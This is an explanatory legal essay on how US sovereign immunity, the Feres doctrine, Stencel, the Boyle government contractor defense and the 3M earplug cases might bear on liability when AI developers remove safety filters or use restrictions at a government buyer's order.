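# How contractor immunity and liability law affect AI developers' safety restrictions in government and military work

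## Who can be sued when a government's AI system causes harm

Government agencies buy AI models from private developers, often with safety restrictions that limit what the system will do or what the buyer may do with it. Liability law determines who must compensate a person injured by such a system. Contractor immunity is a group of mostly judge-made rules that sometimes shield a company from these claims because it was doing the government's work. Both matter when a government buyer tells a developer to remove a restriction and someone later gets hurt. Nearly all the relevant cases are American and concern older products and services. No court appears to have applied them to an AI model, so any conclusions about AI must be inferred from them.

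Suppose a defense ministry uses a model to flag suspicious vehicles near a base. The developer has added a filter that withholds low-confidence alerts. Officials find that the filter slows the guards down, and the developer switches it off on their orders. Weeks later the system mistakenly flags a plumber's van, guards raise a barrier in front of it, and the van swerves into a bystander.

Orders of this kind are now plausible. In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to add an any-lawful-use clause to its AI contracts within 180 days. Such a clause lets the government use an AI system for any purpose the law allows. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), the procurement scholar Tillipman interprets the memo as applying to the safeguards inside a model as well as the terms of its contract. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused to drop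 its restrictions, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk.

The bystander could sue up to three parties: the government, the model developer and, in some cases, an integrator. An integrator is a company, often a large defense contractor, that builds the model into a bigger product and sells that product to the government. The bystander's status matters just as much, because American law treats soldiers, civilians in the United States and civilians abroad very differently.

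### Why the government is often out of reach

Under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, a private person cannot sue a government without its consent. For most of American history, people injured by federal employees had only one practical remedy, which was to ask Congress to pass a private bill paying them, as the congressional researchers Contino and Kuersten explain in *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)* (2023). Congress gave a general consent to tort suits in 1946 with the Federal Tort Claims Act. The United States Code's *Tort Claims Procedure* (2023), the chapter that contains most of the Act, makes the United States liable for torts (civil wrongs other than breach of contract) to the same extent as a private individual, except that it never owes punitive damages. A claimant must first take the claim to the agency concerned, and a judge, not a jury, tries any lawsuit that follows. The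 government paid about $525 million under the Act in fiscal year 2022.

The Federal Tort Claims Act covers only the torts of federal employees, and its definition of a federal agency excludes contractors. Whether someone counts as an employee depends mainly on whether the government has the power to supervise the person's daily work in detail, which is why courts have usually treated nurse anesthetists at federal hospitals as employees and physicians there as contractors. A developer whose own engineers maintain its model would presumably count as a contractor. In the example, the official's order is the act of a federal employee, so the bystander can at least try to sue the United States over it. If the engineers botched the change, that is the developer's tort alone. The bystander cannot sue the official personally, because the Act protects employees acting within the scope of their job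 even where an exception also protects the government.

Most of the difficulty lies in the exceptions, the broadest of which is the discretionary-function exception. It keeps the government immune for decisions that involve judgment and that public policy considerations could inform. Courts first ask whether a federal statute, regulation or policy prescribed a specific course of action. If one did, the employee had no discretion and the exception does not apply. Otherwise, courts ask whether the employee's choice was of a kind open to policy analysis. If it was, the exception applies even if the official never weighed policy considerations or weighed them badly. According to Contino and Kuersten, the government has used the exception to defeat claims over radiation, asbestos, Agent Orange and HIV.

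An order to switch off the filter would probably count as a protected decision, since it trades more false alarms for fewer missed threats. The bystander's best argument would be that a binding federal rule required the filter, because the discretionary-function exception does not cover an employee who breaks a specific mandatory directive. A weaker argument would be that nobody made a policy choice. Courts have refused protection for plain carelessness, as when a naval base let toxic mold grow on food in its store, and an official who disabled the filter by clicking the wrong box might be treated the same way. Recasting the case as a product-defect claim is unlikely to help. The LSU Law Center notes that courts generally dispose of product claims against the federal government on contractor or discretionary-function grounds.

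Two further exceptions matter for military systems. The combatant-activities exception preserves immunity for claims arising out of the combatant activities of the armed forces in time of war. In *Clark v. United States* (1996), a federal court held that it barred a claim in which an Army sergeant argued that toxins in Saudi Arabia and the Army's own injections had caused birth defects in a child he conceived after returning from the Gulf War. The foreign-country exception bars every claim for an injury suffered abroad, wherever the careless act took place. In a 2017 case, a family lost their claim over a child's birth injury in Spain, even though Air Force officials in California had approved their move to a base there with poor medical facilities.

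So if the base in the example is in another country, it makes no difference that an official in Virginia gave the order. A foreign civilian may be able to file an administrative claim instead. The Army's claims regulations in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations) lift the foreign-country exclusion for several classes of claim, including some that arise overseas. The same list excludes combat claims with no such exception.

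If the ministry is foreign, an American court would apply the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act instead. That act contains a discretionary-function exception copied from the Tort Claims Act. Keitner, a law professor at UC Davis, argues that the exception should be removed because foreign governments' immunity differs fundamentally from that of the United States.

A separate rule, which appears nowhere in the Act's text, limits suits by service members. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court dismissed three claims: one over a death in a barracks fire, another over a towel that an Army surgeon had left in a patient's stomach, and a third over a death after treatment by Army surgeons. It held that the government is not liable to service members for injuries that arise out of activity "incident to service". Lower courts have read that phrase broadly. Staff Sergeant Cameron Beck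 was off duty and riding his motorcycle home to lunch when a federal employee distracted by her phone drove into his path on an Air Force base and killed him. The lower courts dismissed his widow's suit, and the Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal in *Beck v. United States* (2025). Justice Thomas dissented and again called for the Court to overrule *Feres*. Justice Sotomayor agreed that the rule is hard to justify but thought that Congress, rather than the Court, should change it.

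Congress has so far done this piecemeal. In 2019 it created payments, outside the Tort Claims Act, for some military medical malpractice. A bipartisan bill modeled on that kind of legislation would let service members sue over sexual assault (Kime, *Bipartisan bill would let service members sue US military for sexual assault*, 2026). Neither measure would help a soldier injured by a faulty AI system. If the bystander in the example is a soldier on duty, the claim against the United States fails under *Feres* before a court considers whether switching off the filter was reasonable.

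*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) describes the state as legally accountable for military action even as it comes to depend on commercial suppliers of models and infrastructure. That may well be right about responsibility, but it often does little to help an injured person get compensation in an American court.

### Why plaintiffs turn to contractors

A contractor does not automatically share the government's immunity, so a plaintiff who cannot sue the government can try to sue the contractor instead. Winston Hencely, a soldier badly injured by a suicide bomber in Afghanistan, sued the contractor that employed the bomber, and the U.S. Supreme Court allowed his claims to proceed in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026).

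Such claims normally rest on state law. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers it almost certain that some form of tort liability already applies to the developers of the most capable AI models, for at least some harms. Three kinds of claim are likely to come up:

- Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken, where that failure causes an injury. The bystander might say that the developer switched off the filter without testing what would happen.
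- A design defect is a fault in the planned design of a product, as opposed to a fault in making one unit of it. Here the claim would be that a vehicle-flagging system with no confidence filter is a bad design.
- Failure to warn is liability for not telling users or buyers about a danger that the seller knew or should have known about, such as a sharp rise in false alarms.

The contractor's main protection is preemption, which means federal law displaces state law when the two conflict. The government contractor defense, for example, blocks some claims over designs that the government approved.

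An integrator makes it harder to know whom to sue. Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks partly through a system sold by the software company Palantir, and Tillipman points out that in such cases the rights and restrictions may be spread over several contracts. The developer's own agreement with the government may therefore not determine how soldiers use the model. Skubisz-Gonzalez gives a hardware example in *Has the law of products liability kept up with current military contractor practice?* Microsoft won the contract for an Army mixed-reality headset in 2018, and the defense company Anduril took it over in April 2025. Microsoft now supplies the headset it developed, while Anduril handles the software and the integration. If the connection between the headset and the software fails in the field, it is unclear which company would be liable. Confidentiality can also limit the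 evidence a plaintiff sees, so an injured soldier might never learn which part failed.

### Stencel Aero and the contractor's own losses

A developer that loses such a case will want the ministry to reimburse it under an indemnity, which is a promise by one party to pay another's legal losses. Some states' laws also impose a duty to indemnify without any promise, where one party was mainly to blame and the other only passively at fault. A developer cannot use this duty to recover from the ministry when the injured person is a soldier.

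The U.S. Supreme Court closed it in *Stencel Aero Engineering Corp. v. United States* (1977). In June 1973 the ejection system of an F-100 fighter malfunctioned during a midair emergency and permanently injured Captain John Donham of the Missouri Air National Guard. He received a pension of about $1,500 a month and sued both the United States and Stencel, the manufacturer, for $2.5 million. *Feres* barred his claim against the government. Stencel then argued that the government should cover whatever Stencel might have to pay Donham, because the government had written the specifications, supplied some of the components, and had sole custody of the system ever since.

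The Court refused, for the reasons behind *Feres*. The government's relationship with its weapons suppliers is as distinctively federal as the one with its soldiers, so its liability should not vary with the state where an accident happens. Veterans' benefits cap what the government owes for a service injury, and reimbursing the manufacturer would get around that cap. A trial over the government's share of the blame would also lead courts to second-guess military orders, no matter who sued.

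Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Brennan, objected that the last point applies equally to suits that *Feres* does not bar. If the same malfunction had sent the ejection system into a civilian's house, the civilian could have sued the government and the manufacturer could have sought indemnity. Officers would then have had to testify about each other's decisions, just as they would in Donham's case. The objection is a good one, and the majority did not really answer it. Much as Marshall feared, a contractor's position now depends on who was hurt. In *Lockheed v. United States* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the compensation statute for civilian federal employees does not stop a contractor from seeking indemnity from the government.

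The majority saw no unfairness to Stencel, because its relationship with the government was commercial. In a footnote, the majority reasoned that Stencel could have accounted for the risk when it negotiated its contract, since lower courts had been barring such claims since 1964. But according to another footnote, Stencel had no contract with the United States and was a subcontractor of North American Rockwell. A developer that sells its model through an integrator is in much the same position, because it can negotiate a higher price or an indemnity only with the integrator.

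Applying *Stencel*, a case about ejection seats, to AI models is an inference, though the Court's reasons do not depend on the type of equipment. If it holds, a developer that switches off a filter on the ministry's orders and then has to pay an injured soldier cannot use tort law to recover any of the money from the ministry, so it would need a written promise of reimbursement. Contractors have noticed the general problem. In Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling*, a lawyer who represents them suggested that they may want to press for indemnity when they negotiate with the government.

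The table shows the legal position for each kind of bystander. The entries on AI developers and integrators apply rules that courts made for other contractors.

| Injured person | Claim against the United States | Claim against the developer or integrator | Can the contractor recover from the United States in tort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier, injured in the course of service | *Feres* bars it | Possible, subject to contractor defenses | No, under *Stencel* |
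| Civilian, injured in the United States | Possible, but the discretionary-function exception often defeats it | Possible, subject to contractor defenses | Possibly, subject to the same exceptions |
| Civilian, injured abroad | The foreign-country exception bars it; in wartime the combatant-activities exception may too | Possible, though foreign law may govern | Probably not, since the same exceptions would apply |

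### Three kinds of safety restriction

Because the government is often not a defendant, much depends on exactly which restrictions the developer removed. Developers restrict their models in three main ways, and the differences could matter in court. The analysis below applies general product law to AI and is not settled doctrine.

A developer trains a model to decline certain requests, and the resulting behavior is spread through the model's numerical parameters, so it can't simply be switched off. To remove a trained refusal, the developer has to train the model further or supply a different version. The ministry then receives a product that the developer has redesigned, which makes a design-defect claim the natural one. Many courts decide such claims with a risk-utility test, under which a design is defective if a reasonable safer alternative would have reduced the risk at acceptable cost.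 The plaintiff could cite the version the developer was selling before the ministry objected as that alternative.

A runtime filter is a separate program that checks requests or answers as they pass and blocks some of them. It can be disabled for one customer without changing the model, so who disabled it matters for liability. As *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) notes, product law generally limits a manufacturer's responsibility for misuse, or for changes after the sale, that it could not reasonably have foreseen. A developer could try that argument if the integrator had quietly turned the filter off. It would have to explain why it did not foresee this, which is harder now that the Pentagon has said in writing that it wants models without such constraints. A developer that turned the filter off itself could not make the argument.

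Unlike trained refusals and filters, which are technical safeguards built into the system, a use restriction exists only in a contract or usage policy. Deleting one does not change the product, so it is hard to see how the deletion could make the design defective. A plaintiff would have a stronger claim in negligence, arguing that the developer agreed to a use it had previously thought unsafe and citing the old clause as evidence of what it knew. The plaintiff might also claim failure to warn. A clause that forbids using a model to select targets without human review also serves as a warning to the buyer that the developer does not trust the model to do that job, and deleting the clause may remove that warning.

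Causation would be a problem for this plaintiff, though it might not be for the others. Engineers can rerun the system with the filter on to see whether it would have held back the alert about the van, but no similar test can show what the ministry would have done if the clause had still been in the contract. Tillipman observes that a vendor's remedies for a breach generally arrive after the contested use has happened, so the developer could plausibly argue that the ministry would have gone ahead even with the clause in place.

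## The helicopter hatch the government approved

If an injured person claims that a system was badly designed because it lacked a safeguard, a developer that removed the safeguard on official orders will answer that the government chose the design. The legal basis for that defense is the Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). The case arose when a Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia Beach during a training exercise in April 1983. The copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned because he could not get out. The escape hatch opened outward, so water pressure held it shut, and other equipment obstructed the handle.

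*Boyle as Constitutional Preemption* (2025) explains that the family could not sue the United States or the officials who approved the specifications, because all of them were immune. Boyle's father instead sued the manufacturer, the Sikorsky division of United Technologies, under Virginia law. He argued that Sikorsky had botched a repair to the flight controls and that the hatch was defectively designed. A jury awarded $725,000 without saying which theory it accepted. The appeals court overturned the award. It found no proof that Sikorsky, rather than the Navy, had done the faulty repair, and held that federal law barred the claim about the hatch. The Supreme Court agreed, five to four, that federal law can bar such a claim.

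### Why state law gave way

No statute protected Sikorsky, so Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, had to find a conflict between Virginia law and some federal policy. He began with the government's interest in buying equipment. If a state holds manufacturers liable for designs that the government specified, they will refuse to build them or raise their prices. But he thought this interest was not enough without a "significant conflict", and he used examples to show where one arises.

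Suppose the government orders an air conditioner and specifies its cooling capacity but not how to build it, and state law requires a certain safety feature. The manufacturer can include the feature and still fulfill the contract, so state law applies. Sikorsky could not satisfy both its contract, which called for one kind of hatch, and Virginia law, which on the father's theory required another. Even a direct conflict like this does not always displace state law. A procurement officer who orders stock helicopters by model number has shown no interest in which way the hatch opens, so the manufacturer remains liable.

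The air conditioner is probably the closer comparison for most AI purchases, though this is an inference. An agency might require a model to summarize a thousand reports an hour and put nothing in the contract about safety filters. The developer could meet that target with a filter in place, so the contract's silence would not protect it if it left the filter out.

Scalia found the federal policy in the discretionary-function exception. Choosing a military design is the kind of judgment the exception protects, including "the trade-off between greater safety and greater combat effectiveness". If juries could second-guess that choice in suits against contractors, contractors would raise their prices and pass the cost to the government. Several lower courts had instead based the defense on *Feres*, the rule against suits by service members. Scalia thought *Feres* would protect contractors too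 much, because it would cover stock equipment that injured a soldier, and too little, because a civilian could still sue over the noise of a fighter's engines. The defense he adopted does not depend on whether the injured person is a soldier or a civilian.

A contractor avoids state-law liability for a design defect in military equipment if it can show that:

1. federal officials approved specifications that were reasonably precise;
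2. the product matched those specifications; and
3. the supplier warned the government of any danger in using the product that it knew about and officials did not.

The Court did not decide whether Sikorsky had met this test. It sent the case back because the appeals court might have weighed the evidence itself, which is a jury's job unless the evidence could support only one answer.

Justice Brennan, joined by Justices Marshall and Blackmun, objected that the approving officer might have rubber-stamped the design without noticing the defect. He thought the defense would also spread well beyond weapons, to "any made-to-order gadget" that the government bought after looking at plans, and even to the elevators in its buildings. Congress had considered bills to protect contractors but passed none. Brennan also doubted that liability would cost the government money overall, because it gives contractors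 a reason to prevent injuries to soldiers and federal employees, and the government bears much of the cost of those injuries. Justice Stevens dissented separately, arguing that Congress should decide how to balance efficient procurement against individual rights.

Brennan's economic point is strong for defects that nobody noticed, but weaker where officers knowingly gave up some safety for something else, because a contractor could then avoid liability only by overriding their decision. Lower courts have addressed part of his concern by asking what the officers actually examined. But the legal basis of the defense remains contested. *Boyle as Constitutional Preemption* proposes a constitutional rationale instead, and in *Hencely* the U.S. Supreme Court read *Boyle* narrowly, as protecting a contractor only when the government directed the very thing at issue.

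### Real review and rubber stamps

The federal appeals courts, most of them numbered regional circuits, have largely defined the three elements. The Fifth Circuit's *Trevino v. General Dynamics Corp* (1989) shows how an official signature may not count as approval. Five Navy divers died aboard the submarine *Grayback* in 1982. They were draining a flooded chamber with its ventilation valve only partly open, and a vacuum formed.

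The Navy had set out the design concept in a 339-page document, with two pages and a diagram on the diving system. The Navy wanted a lighted, air-filled enclosure from which a diver could work all the controls. General Dynamics drew up the detailed design and put the valve's hand wheel outside that enclosure. The diver who did the draining could not tell whether the valve was fully open. A government employee signed every drawing in a box marked "approved", but the Navy never carried out a formal safety review. The trial judge assigned 80% of the fault to General Dynamics and 20% to the Navy, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the judgment against the company.

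In *Kerstetter v. Pacific Scientific* (2000), the Fifth Circuit explained that a "substantive review" of the contractor's specifications is enough, so officials do not have to write the specifications themselves.

The Ninth Circuit's *Getz v. The Boeing Co* (2011) is a good example of such a review and the closest of these cases to software. An Army Chinook helicopter crashed in Afghanistan in 2007 after one engine suddenly shut down, killing eight servicemen and severely injuring fourteen. Army investigators suspected an electrical fault in the computer that controlled the fuel flow. The manufacturers' investigators thought the engine had taken in too much water and ice, and that a system for relighting it automatically might have prevented the crash.

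Honeywell, which built the engine, wrote in its specifications: "Continuous duty ignition capability is not provided." Army engineers had reviewed Honeywell's analyses and test plans, attended design meetings, and known that automatic relighting was available. The court held that they had made a real choice to do without it. It reached the same conclusion about the engine computer, whose specifications included diagrams, fault-monitoring procedures and troubleshooting algorithms. Army engineers had rejected one specification for the control system and made the supplier, Goodrich, address their concerns. Goodrich's remaining discretion over how to implement the requirements did not defeat the defense.

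The Fifth Circuit's *In re Katrina Canal Breaches Litigation* (2010) is a point of comparison. A contractor had dug up and refilled land near the New Orleans levees for the Army Corps of Engineers. Property owners and others whose land flooded after Hurricane Katrina blamed the soil the contractor had used and how it had compacted that soil. The Corps had approved the work plans after a long exchange of comments, and the final proposal stated that "no compaction testing will be required". The contractor argued that leaving out a standard was itself a decision by the Corps.

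The court accepted that the Corps had decided not to set one, but rejected the defense anyway. Otherwise, an agency could immunize everything a contractor did under vague instructions by deliberately approving them. If the Corps had required, say, 95% on a standard density test, there would have been a government decision to protect. According to Inside Government Contracts (2017), some observers thought the ruling weakened the defense for construction and other public works.

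In both *Getz* and *Katrina*, approved documents recorded that something would be left out. In *Getz*, the Army accepted an engine without automatic relighting, so Honeywell had nothing left to decide about that feature. In *Katrina*, the Corps waived testing, but its contractor could still choose the soil and the method. This suggests that a government buyer that wants less restrictive AI would be making a design choice if it instructed a developer to ship a model without a particular filter, but probably not if it said that the developer need not run safety tests.

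### An intended design with unwanted results

Courts have defined conformity as something narrower than a product working as promised. In the Eleventh Circuit's *Harduvel v. General Dynamics Corporation* (1989), an F-16 pilot's widow argued that wires had rubbed together and cut the power to his instruments, so he lost his bearings in cloud. A jury found defects in both the plane's design and its manufacture and awarded $3.1 million.

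The appeals court reversed, distinguishing "an unintended configuration", such as a badly assembled part, from an intended one that produces unwanted results. The defense excludes only the former. Her evidence showed a risk common to F-16s, which packed many wires close together, and the Air Force had kept buying the plane with full knowledge of the problem. The defect was therefore part of the approved design, even though nobody wanted the wires to rub.

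*Getz* applied the same idea to performance goals. The plaintiffs pointed out that the government had contracted for a helicopter that could keep flying in such weather. The Ninth Circuit replied that if missing a general goal counted as nonconformity, any accident caused by a design would defeat the defense. The Army had spent years testing the helicopter and its engine, and had signed a form certifying that the delivered parts matched the specifications. The court held that this was enough to show that the helicopter conformed, because there was no evidence of a hidden manufacturing defect.

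Courts also compare the actual product with its specifications. In *Michael Determan v. the Boeing Company* (2019), a case involving an Osprey aircraft and sand, the plaintiffs relied on tests in which a generic version of the system at issue missed the government's efficiency requirements. The Ninth Circuit held that those results were not evidence about the system actually installed.

### Why disclosure pays

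The Supreme Court added the warning element because the defense would otherwise encourage manufacturers to hide risks, leaving officials to decide without highly relevant information. A manufacturer that disclosed a risk might lose the contract, while keeping quiet would preserve both the contract and its immunity. Under the warning element, a supplier that hides a known danger loses the defense even if officials reviewed the design carefully and the product matched it exactly.

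In *Densberger v. United Technologies* (2002), the Second Circuit refused to let a manufacturer use the defense after a Black Hawk helicopter crashed while carrying external fuel tanks. A jury had found that the manufacturer failed to warn the Army adequately about how the aircraft handled with the tanks, and the court upheld the verdict.

Suppliers do not have to disclose everything, though. The Court in *Boyle* rejected a stricter test that would have required some contractors to tell the government about safer alternative designs as well as risks. Lower courts have also limited the duty to dangers the supplier actually knows about. In *Getz*, the plaintiffs' evidence suggested at most that the manufacturers should have known that water or ice could stop the engine, which the court held was not enough.

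An AI developer that runs a test and hides the result loses the defense, but it may keep the defense if it never runs the test. The element therefore gives developers a reason to disclose what they know, but not to find out more. A government buyer can partly close this gap by requiring specific tests before it approves a change.

Government approval of a design does not by itself defeat a claim that the supplier failed to warn users. The supplier must also show that the government exercised its discretion over the warnings and that the supplier gave the warnings the government required. This was easy to show in *Getz* because the Army controlled the contents of the operator's manual. It would be harder for an AI developer that writes its own user guide, unless officials reviewed the guide too.

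### Civilian agencies and hosted models

*Boyle* concerned military equipment, and appeals courts disagree about whether the defense also applies to nonmilitary products. In *Carley v. Wheeled Coach* (1993), the Third Circuit allowed a supplier of nonmilitary goods, in this case an ambulance, to use it. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has limited it to military equipment. In *Katrina*, the Fifth Circuit did not decide the question because the plaintiffs had raised it too late.

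The Third Circuit's position fits the reasoning of *Boyle* better, since the discretionary-function exception protects civilian agencies as well as the military. But judges created this defense without a statute, which is a reason to keep it narrow. If the split persists, a developer that sells the same model to the Army and to a benefits agency might have the defense for the first sale but not the second, depending on where the injured person sues.

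Many AI developers also sell access to models they run on their own servers, which looks more like a service than a product. In 2003 the Eleventh Circuit held that the defense can cover service contracts, as Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering's *International Aviation, Defense, and Aerospace Alert* (2003) reported. That extension has been less secure since *Hencely*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court stressed that *Boyle* involved a contract to supply equipment.

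### An order to disable a refusal filter

The answers in this example are inferences from the cases on aircraft, a submarine and levees.

Suppose the Army uses a model to study drone images and suggest targets to an artillery unit. The developer has added a refusal filter that stops the model from suggesting any building that may have civilians inside. On a training range in Nevada, the filter keeps rejecting empty plywood buildings, and officers want it off. The developer shows them test results in which the model suggested an occupied building in 1 of 1,000 trials with the filter on and 9 of 1,000 with it off. The officers question the engineers, ask for another round of trials, and then sign an order to disable that filter, by name, in a specific version of the model. Weeks later, the model suggests a hut where a maintenance worker is sheltering, and a shell injures her.

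She sues the developer under Nevada law, arguing that a targeting model without the filter is defectively designed and that the earlier version was a safer alternative. The developer has a strong defense because officers chose the exact feature at issue after a real review, knew the failure rates, and received a version that matched their order. The developer would still need to prove this with evidence such as test reports, meeting notes and testimony from the officers. In *Getz* the manufacturers won without a trial largely because Army officials confirmed what they had reviewed and nobody contradicted them.

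Suppose the officers had written only that the developer should remove "unnecessary restrictions on lawful military use", and the developer's engineers decided that the filter was one of them. As in *Katrina*, the contractor would have made the important choice, so the defense would probably fail. An any-lawful-use clause without more specific instructions has the same weakness, because it sets out what the government may do with the system but not how the developer should build it. The developer could solve the problem by sending the Army a list of the filters it proposes to disable, with the risks of each, and waiting for an answer. *Trevino* suggests that an officer's signature on the list would not help if the officer had not read it.

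Even with a detailed order, the developer could lose the defense by withholding a test result. Suppose it had also run trials in blowing dust, in which the model without its filter suggested an occupied building 60 times out of 1,000, but left them out of the report. If the Army did not know of this danger from its own work, the developer has failed the warning element. It could argue that the officers would have signed anyway, but *Boyle* does not make an exception for warnings that would have changed nothing. Even without the defense, the developer would be liable only if the worker proved her case under Nevada law.

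Suppose next that the developer disclosed everything but delivered a model the Army hadn't approved. To make the system less cautious, it disabled the filter and also retrained the model, and the new version often mistakes occupied huts for empty ones. If the retraining caused the injury, the developer has no defense, because the product departed from the specification. If the worker sues only over the missing filter, the developer may still be protected, since courts apply the elements of the defense to the particular feature behind each claim.

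Finally, the Army's engineers might remove the filter without involving the developer. The developer would then hardly need *Boyle*, because it could argue that someone else altered the system, though that defense might fail if it should have foreseen the change. The worker's complaint would really be against the United States, which could invoke the discretionary-function exception.

The answer might differ if the engineers had followed a removal procedure that the developer wrote, because courts care more about who made the design choice than about who carried it out. In *Trevino*, the Navy did all the construction itself, using General Dynamics's drawings, and the company still lost.

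### Can a government specify an AI model precisely?

The refusal-filter example may be too tidy. Koesters and Lemons argue in *The Dual-Use AI Boom* that all three elements are harder to satisfy for AI, because specifications tend to describe what a system should do and not how it should work, conformity is probabilistic, and developers usually understand how their systems fail better than the government does. Case law supports this objection. The Ninth Circuit requires more than performance criteria, so a contract for a model that identifies vehicles with 95% accuracy looks like the contract that specified only an air conditioner's cooling capacity.

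New technology makes the problem worse because buyers often don't know what to ask for. Skubisz-Gonzalez describes a 2022 audit of the Army's mixed-reality headset. The Army's only criterion for judging the system was whether soldiers accepted it, but the product description included no way to measure that. Skubisz-Gonzalez doubts that the defense would apply to such a contract and asks whether anyone could have written reasonably precise specifications for the headset.

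The best reply is that a court would look at the feature that the injured person blames, so it would not need a precise specification for the whole model. Nobody can describe in useful detail what each of a model's billions of parameters does, but an officer can specify that a named filter be off, which is a design choice like leaving automatic relighting out of an engine.

The point about probability is also weaker than it seems. A model that errs in 9 of 1,000 trials may be the model the officers approved, errors included. In *Harduvel*'s terms, it is an intended configuration with unwanted results. The parties could check conformity by comparing the delivered files and settings with the approved ones, which is easier than checking eleven miles of aircraft wiring. The warning element is meant to address the developer's greater knowledge of how its system fails. That knowledge makes the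 defense harder to establish, but a developer can satisfy the element by telling the government what it knows.

This reply works less well for trained refusals, because neither side can fully predict what else will change when the developer retrains the model. Officials could test one fixed version thoroughly and approve it, much as the Air Force kept buying F-16s with known wiring problems. A court might accept that approval, or it might equally decide that the officials had only ordered a model by its version number, like the stock helicopter in *Boyle*. The outcome would probably depend on whether the officials had examined the change in refusals or only the model's overall scores.

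Frequent updates are another difficulty. If the developer replaces a hosted model every month, the Army may soon be using a version that nobody there has reviewed. An old approval might still cover leaving a filter off, but it would not cover new behavior that makes leaving it off more dangerous. To keep the defense, the developer would have to freeze the approved version or bring the officers new test results before each update.

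So the objection is largely wrong about a safeguard that officials examined and removed by name, although it mostly holds for a model's general performance. If the worker in Nevada could show that the model was bad at recognizing buildings, the order about the filter would not protect the developer from that claim.

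## The 3M earplugs, a stock product sold to the military

In the aircraft cases, military engineers had spent years reviewing designs before the accidents. Agencies also buy products that a company has already designed. The military's purchase of one such product, an earplug, led to more than 293,000 claims against 3M and its subsidiary Aearo Technologies.

The Combat Arms earplug had an olive end that blocked steady noise and a yellow end with a filter meant to soften gunfire while letting speech through. Aearo, which 3M acquired in 2007, patented the flanged tips in 1989, and a French-German research institute invented the filter. Judge Casey Rodgers, who oversaw the federal lawsuits in Florida, described what happened next in a July 2020 order.

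In December 1997 Doug Ohlin, who managed the Army's hearing conservation program, met both organizations. The institute offered three configurations, and Ohlin preferred a two-ended plug because it would be easier to hand out and use. Aearo designed one and sent him 25 samples. In April 1999 he told the company that the samples were too long for the Army's carrying case, might increase wind noise and stuck out too far to fit under a Kevlar helmet, which he called "a show stopper". Aearo shortened the plug and sent new samples, which Ohlin had accepted by mid-May. He never saw a design drawing, and the Army never issued a specification.

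The military began buying the earplugs in July 1999. Four months later, Aearo realized it had never tested how much noise the finished product blocked. In July 2000, two employees described the test results in an internal document known as the Flange Report. The plug was too short for some people to insert properly, especially those with medium or large ear canals. The outer flanges could also loosen the plug, often without the wearer noticing. The testers got acceptable results by folding those flanges back first, a step that was not part of the original design.

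The two sides disputed how much Aearo had told the government about its tests, but the Army never received the Flange Report. The report first left the company in 2014, when 3M had to produce it in a lawsuit with a competitor, Moldex-Metric. 3M then discontinued the earplug.

### Why the judge rejected the defense

3M argued that it had built the earplug to the military's specifications. Rodgers ruled that the government contractor defense failed as a matter of law, so 3M could not present it to a jury.

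Her first reason was that Aearo had no contract with the Army when it designed the earplug. The later purchase orders did not cover the design, and even the 2006 supply contract used a form for commercial items. *Boyle* protects the government's interest in getting its work done through contractors. Rodgers saw no such interest when a company designs a product hoping the government will buy it.

Rodgers also held that the Army had not approved reasonably precise specifications. Aearo had nearly thirty pages of drawings and descriptions but sent none of them to the Army. 3M's lawyers argued that working samples were "far better" than drawings, but she replied that accepting a sample is not the same as reviewing its design. Ohlin's complaints about the case and the helmet did not help 3M either, because he had named a problem and left Aearo to solve it. Aearo alone chose among several ways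 to shorten the plug.

Rodgers acknowledged that the earplug was much simpler than a fighter aircraft but did not think this excused 3M. In an earlier case, the specifications for a utility lineman's leather belt ran to about eleven pages.

Because the defense failed at the first element, Rodgers did not decide whether Aearo had warned the Army adequately. The Flange Report therefore played no direct part in the ruling, though hiding it may still be why 3M lost the defense. Courts see evidence of approval when the government learns of a defect, investigates it, decides on a remedy and keeps ordering the same design, but Aearo never gave the Army the chance to do that.

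Under Eleventh Circuit precedent, the defense could block the claims that 3M had failed to warn soldiers only if the government had forbidden a warning or required one that conflicted with state law. Two Aearo employees testified that Ohlin had told the company to leave instructions out of bulk shipments because military audiologists would train soldiers in person. Rodgers answered that Aearo could still have printed warnings on the outside of the boxes, and that Ohlin had said nothing about what a warning should contain.

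The Eighth Circuit viewed the same testimony more favorably in *Christopher Graves v. 3M Company* (2021). It found the defense plausible enough to move some failure-to-warn claims from state to federal court. Those claims came from employees of defense contractors who had received their earplugs from the military. Claims from people who had bought theirs commercially went back to state court. The court did not decide whether the defense would succeed.

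3M lost ten of the sixteen test trials that followed. Its attempt to resolve the claims through bankruptcy stalled, and Rodgers ordered its chief executive to attend settlement talks in Florida, as Fortune (2023) reported. That August, 3M (2023) announced it would contribute $6.0 billion by 2029, including $1.0 billion in its own stock. According to 3M's *Combat Arms Earplugs Settlement Moves to Final Resolution* (2024), more than 249,000 claimants registered and courts dismissed over 41,000 other claims. 3M's contribution averages roughly $24,000 per registered claimant, before fees and costs.

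### When the government buys off the shelf

The plaintiffs also argued that Aearo's sale of an earplug with the same features to civilians alone ruled out the defense, but Rodgers did not decide that question. The argument comes from *Boyle*, where the Supreme Court compared an officer who orders stock helicopters by model number with a private buyer, who can still sue the manufacturer for negligence even though "he got precisely what he ordered".

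The Ninth Circuit turned that remark into a rule in *In re Hawaii Federal Asbestos Cases* (1992). Sailors and shipyard workers had developed asbestosis or cancer after breathing dust from insulation on Navy ships. The manufacturers sold the same insulation to oil refineries and chemical plants, and one manufacturer's executive testified that the Navy bought "very, very, little" by comparison. The court held that the defense does not cover goods that commercial customers can readily buy in substantially similar form.

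It reasoned that such goods reflect what private customers want, so a court can hear a lawsuit over their design without second-guessing a military judgment. It also reasoned that the manufacturer has already included the cost of ordinary lawsuits in its price, so losing immunity on its sales to one customer is unlikely to change what it charges.

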